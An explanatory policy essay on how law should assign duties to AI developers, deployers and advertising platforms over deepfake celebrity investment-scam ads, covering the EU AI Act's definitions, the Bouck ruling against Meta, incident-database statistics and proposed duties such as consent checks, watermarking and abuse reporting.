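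Some American laws protect the person whose face or voice the fraudsters copy. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, allows claims against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a similar national right. The Tennessee law probably does not cover general-purpose video generators, and the claim belongs to the celebrity, not to the person who lost the money.

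*Bouck* comes closest to holding an AI company liable for a scam, because the judge treated the output of Meta's tools as Meta's own content. The same reasoning could apply to the advertisements that Meta's Advantage+ tool wrote for Horwitz. In both cases Meta deployed the tools and sold the advertising space. The ruling would not obviously apply to a developer if a stranger used its model to make a fake and then advertised it elsewhere.

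## What should be asked of model developers and deployers?

None of the refund schemes makes AI companies pay, so any duties on these companies have to cover how they build, sell and supervise their tools. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties of this kind, but its terms differ from those the industry normally uses.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The Act divides companies differently from everyday usage, in which a developer trains a model and a deployer builds it into a product. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.

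A company that builds someone else's model into a video app is a provider, and its professional customers are the deployers. A gang that uses the app to make a fake Starmer advertisement is the deployer of that app.

| Party | Everyday word | Under the AI Act | Marking and labelling duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trains a model and runs its own generator | Developer | Provider | Mark the output |
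| Company that only publishes a free, open-source model | Developer | Provider of a model | None, though the Commission encourages marking |
| Company that builds another firm's model into an app | Deployer | Provider | Mark the output |
| Advertiser or gang that makes a celebrity video with the app | Customer | Deployer | Label the deepfake |
| Platform that only shows the advertisement | Platform | Neither | None, though the Commission encourages it to keep existing marks |

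The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these terms to advertising. A company outside the EU that generates a celebrity deepfake for an advertisement shown in the EU is a deployer, but a company that leaves the use of AI to an agency it hires is not. A gang can't claim the exception for personal use, because any activity that regularly earns its members money counts as professional. Someone who retrains an existing system and offers it under their own name becomes a provider, so the seller of a customised face-swapping service has a duty to mark its output, but will presumably not comply.

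The table's second row shows the biggest gap for this fraud. An open-source app has to meet the marking rules, but a free, open-source model that others can build into an app does not. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* lists the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which include technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties specifically concerns impersonation.

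### The argument for asking little of developers

The case for a light duty on developers has four steps:

1. A developer sees a request and the resulting clip, but not the counterfeit news page, the phone calls or the payment.
2. Whether the clip does harm depends on those things, so a model that refused every clip a fraudster could use would also refuse many honest customers.
3. A fraudster who meets a refusal can use another tool.
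4. The duty should fall on whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply, and that is someone closer to the victim or the money.

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for the first two steps. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email leads the reader to a harmful link or attachment. They point out that "phishing emails are just regular emails". The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the only way to reliably stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. The same is true of a clip in which a broadcaster recommends saving for retirement.

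Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for material that is harmful however people use it, such as child sexual abuse images. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. Developers can still block all nudes, which they think is a worthwhile tradeoff.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) supports the claim that other tools will be available. Some developers release models without safeguards because safeguards can make a product worse. Thieves may also steal models that nobody meant to release. Even if some countries require safeguards, others probably won't.

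The argument's first step is weak because it treats the model and the company that runs it as the same thing. The model may have access to only one request, but the company sees the customer's whole history and can ask for proof that the person shown agreed to the clip. The argument therefore counts against a duty to recognise fraud but not against a duty to check consent.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either don't help. Celebrity fraud fits that view well. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and they think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses.

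The argument that other tools are available is stronger, but their availability partly depends on developers' own choices. Each company can excuse a missing safeguard by saying that its competitors lack it too, and this stays true as long as they all leave it out. A law covering every hosted service would stop companies from using each other as an excuse, but it could not remove models that people have already downloaded.

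### The argument for asking more

One argument for a heavier duty is that developers earn money from the useful applications of their models, so they should pay for some of the damage. That seems fair, but profiting from a model does not mean the developer could have prevented any particular fraud. A company that gives its model away may earn nothing from the fraudsters who use it, so a charge based on profit would miss the models that organised gangs are most likely to choose.

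A single change by a developer can also affect many users. A company that adds a consent check to its voice-cloning service changes what every customer can do that day, whereas a bank has to talk to victims one at a time. This is the best reason to ask something of developers, since even a small benefit may justify a measure that takes little effort.

Another advantage is that companies can review an account's past requests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that identifying an abusive account afterwards is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. Suppose software flags one in five of a fraudster's requests and one in 100 of an honest customer's. Judging each request separately would let through 80% of the fraudster's and block 1% of the honest customer's. If the company instead reviewed accounts with at least five flagged requests among their first 30, it would pick out 74% of fraudsters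 and only about one in 86,000 honest customers.

The real advantage would be smaller because suspicious requests from honest customers come in clusters. An agency that makes licensed celebrity advertisements might trigger the software every day. The fraudster would also have up to 30 clips by the time of the review, so monitoring helps mainly with the next batch and the police investigation.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose the categories of risk, set the thresholds and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. It argues that this lets them decide which risks to tolerate, when society should make that decision. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it holds that safeguards in the model are not sufficient, but it concludes that the people who built the model should be held responsible.

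There is little good evidence that developers follow when others set a good example. When Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies, four asked users for little more than a ticked box, although stricter competitors had already shown that requiring a recorded consent statement was feasible. That is a reason to require consent checks by law.

This case is weakest where it relies on a developer's records, which can identify a fraudster only if the fraudster used the developer's service and somebody traces the fake to that service.

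### When nobody knows who made the fake

Often nobody knows who developed or deployed the AI system behind an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mostly from news stories. They recorded whether the developer and the deployer were known. In this database, the deployer is whoever is responsible for the system in real use, which in a scam is usually the scammer.

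The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% they were the same organisation. Neither was known in 9.4%, or about 90 incidents, and 80% of these involved deepfakes. Richards and colleagues count 44 attempted or successful scams among these incidents. Nearly all the scams used deepfakes, many of prominent people. In one, scammers posing as Brad Pitt took $850,000 from a French interior decorator over 18 months.

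The 9.4% is a share of the full set of incidents, which includes Tesla crashes and chatbot blunders, where the company's name is obvious. The study does not give the share of deepfake incidents in which the maker was unknown. The database also over-represents surprising stories and English-language news. "Unknown" means only that journalists and editors could not name anyone, while an AI company might have had the answer in its records.

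The developer of the AI tool used in an investment scam may be unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown deepfake technology apps* lists the developer as unknown for a campaign on Meta's platforms that used a fake Rishi Sunak to promote a "Quantum AI" investment platform. A watermark can sometimes help identify the tool. When a picture of Donald Trump using a walker spread in December 2025, fact-checkers found Google's SynthID mark in it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown actors*. The mark pointed to the tool but not to the person who had used it.

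A law that made developers pay for losses traced to their tools would work badly. Suppose investigators traced one fake in ten. For an average British investment scam loss of £14,900, a developer could expect to pay £1,490, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the loss. Multiplying the damages by ten would raise the expected payment to the full loss, but it would make another problem worse. Fakes with a watermark are the easiest to trace, so companies that mark their output would pay most of the damages and have a reason to stop marking it.

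A duty is better if a regulator can check compliance without tracing any particular fake. An inspector can ask a voice-cloning service to copy a colleague's voice and see whether it demands proof of consent. A law that also limited the liability of companies that mark their output and check consent would reward the firms that make tracing possible.

Knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee a response, though. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the 48 incidents with a recorded response. Richards and colleagues also found no responses from big technology companies when other businesses had deployed their language models. The numbers are small, but they suggest that splitting the roles makes it easier for each company to leave the problem to the other.

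They also blame social media companies for hiding who made a deepfake, because people can post one under a pseudonym without declaring its source. A paid advertisement should be easier to trace than an ordinary post because a customer paid the platform for it. So checking the advertiser is a more promising way to find the culprit than tracing the generator.

### When the platform writes the advertisement

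The argument that developers can't see the context mostly fails when one company supplies the AI tool and sells the advertising space. Meta's Advantage+ writes and illustrates advertisements, as it did for the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz. Meta can see the advertiser's request, the tool's output, the link, the account's history and users' complaints. It can't see a bank transfer, but it has enough information to recognise many scams.

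*Bouck*, the American case in which a judge refused Meta the protection of Section 230 for AI-written material, shows that a scam can be suspicious even to someone who hasn't seen the landing page. The advertisements appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the television programme *Shark Tank*, and Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist, promoting a private investment group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The group promised 95% accuracy and returns of 30% to 40% a day, and investors say they lost more than $300 million (American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*). At 30% a day, $250 would grow to about $47,500 in 20 trading days.

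The judge agreed, writing that "even a cursory look would warrant suspicion". Meta replied that software had done the reviewing, but the judge answered that the company had chosen to use software and so could not plead ignorance. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman criticises this part of the ruling as superficial, because the judge did not consider when a company "knows" what its software has processed. That question matters for the fraud claim but less for a duty of care, which could require the software to look for such promises.

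Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, defend the platforms by arguing that Section 230 should protect a generative tool like any other neutral tool, because it depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the purpose is lawful. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about phishing emails, and it is a reasonable defence of a stand-alone image generator. It is weaker for a tool inside an advertising system, where the same company also reviews the result and takes money to show it.

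The ruling also has limits. The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the investors' allegations about the tools were true. In June he dismissed the case because the claim that Meta had helped to make false statements turned it into a securities suit, which federal law barred from being brought under state law.

In the EU, a platform that offers such a tool is its provider, and the advertiser is the deployer. Under the amended Act, the AI Office is the only body that supervises AI built into very large platforms, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. The public can also complain to the Office, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But the transparency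 duties they can complain about only cover marking and disclosure, so a correctly labelled ad would meet them even if its promise were fraudulent.

A more useful duty would be to stop the tool from writing promises of investment returns, or variations on them, until the advertiser has shown that it has a financial regulator's authorisation. Meta already asks for such proof in some countries, so the extra cost should be small. Fraudsters could write the text elsewhere, but they would lose the convenience of ten free variations.

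### Duties that match what each company can see

The table uses "developer" and "deployer" in their everyday senses. A company that does both jobs would have both sets of duties.

| Duty | Who | What they can see or change | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check consent before copying a real person's face or voice | Developers that host a generator | Uploaded photographs and recordings; proof of permission | It blocks satire, and gangs can use downloaded models |
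| Mark the output | Developers, inside the model itself if they publish it | Every file the model makes | Fraudsters will choose tools without marks |
| Report abuse | Developers that host a generator | Refusals, complaints and closed accounts across the service | Companies can choose flattering numbers |
| Share signals with platforms | Developers that host a generator | Whether a removed advertisement matches a file they made | It requires companies to keep records of what honest users create |
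| Check customers' identity | Deployers | Sign-up and payment details | False documents are cheap, and some honest people have none |
| Monitor use | Deployers | Patterns across an account's requests | It means watching everyone, and some honest agencies will look suspicious |

After a developer publishes a model for download, it can perform only the marking duty. The other duties should pass to whoever runs the model as a service, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest for monitoring. A hosting company would then be responsible for the copy on its own servers, no matter who trained the model. No duty on AI companies can make anyone responsible for a copy on a gang's own computer.

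Sharing signals deserves priority because matching removed advertisements against developers' records would show which tools fraudsters use. A developer that found a match could also close the account and send the platform the other clips made with it, so the platform could search for them. If the 250 or so fake Starmer advertisements had come from five accounts, one match per account could have exposed them all. Developers could store a short fingerprint of each file instead of the file itself, which would partly address the privacy objection. If almost nothing matched after a year, that would be good evidence that the gangs use downloaded models, and governments could stop expecting much from the other duties.

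Identity checks would do less to stop fraud than they appear to. If a usable false identity costs £100, as assumed earlier, a gang that made 250 clips before losing its account would pay 40 pence per clip, compared with about £84 to advertise each one. The checks would still help investigators, because even a false identity leaves a payment record and may link several accounts. Asking every hobbyist for a passport would be disproportionate, but a deployer could ask only customers who want to generate clips of a real person saying something new.

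Abuse reports need a common format to be useful. A regulator could require each company to publish how many requests to imitate real people it received, what share it refused, how many appeals succeeded and how many accounts it closed for fraud. Outside testers should measure the failure rate, since companies can't count the fakes they miss.

### The person whose face it is

So far the duties have been judged by whether they save victims money, and duties on AI generators probably don't save much. But Martin Lewis is wronged when someone makes him appear to recommend a scam, even if nobody pays, because the fraudsters are using trust he spent years earning. Tom Hanks, whose likeness fraudsters have used in fake advertisements, has spoken of discussions about treating a person's face and voice as their intellectual property.

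The EU has already accepted this kind of reason for imposing a duty on generators. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the ban on grounds of dignity, autonomy, privacy and the risk of psychological harm. Lawmakers did not require proof that abusers would be unable to find another tool.

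The ban also divides responsibility in a way that a likeness rule could copy. A provider breaks it by offering a system intended for such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces it. Safeguards can include filters, abuse detection and a way to report misuse, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system. If a determined user defeats reasonable safeguards, the provider has not broken the ban, but it must respond to misuse it learns about. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material.

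Copying the intimate-image ban for endorsements would be harder. Lawmakers defended that ban as a proportionate limit on free expression because it is narrow. It covers only realistic material showing identifiable people who have not consented, and it requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards from providers whose systems are not intended to make such material. An endorsement is harder to identify from the clip alone, so a provider could not tell when a rule limited to advertisements applied. A rule covering every realistic clip of a public figure saying something new would also restrict political satire.

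A reasonable compromise is to require consent by default for tools that clone a voice or make a real face speak, and to exempt cartoons and obvious caricature. The rule would hamper realistic satire, which is a real loss, though comedians could still use impressionists and ordinary editing. The case for the rule is weaker for still pictures, which have more uses in news and commentary and can't show a person speaking.

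A generator company can owe Lewis a duty not to take part in faking his endorsement, even if a gang it refuses simply uses another tool to make the same advertisement. The refusal would then leave him no better off, which would defeat a duty meant only to reduce the number of fakes, but not a duty not to take part. A printer who refuses to forge someone's signature has behaved properly even if the forger finds another printer. This reasoning supports consent checks and a quick way for people to complain about copies of themselves. It does not support making a generator company refund a stranger's lost savings, and it does not reduce what platforms and banks should do.
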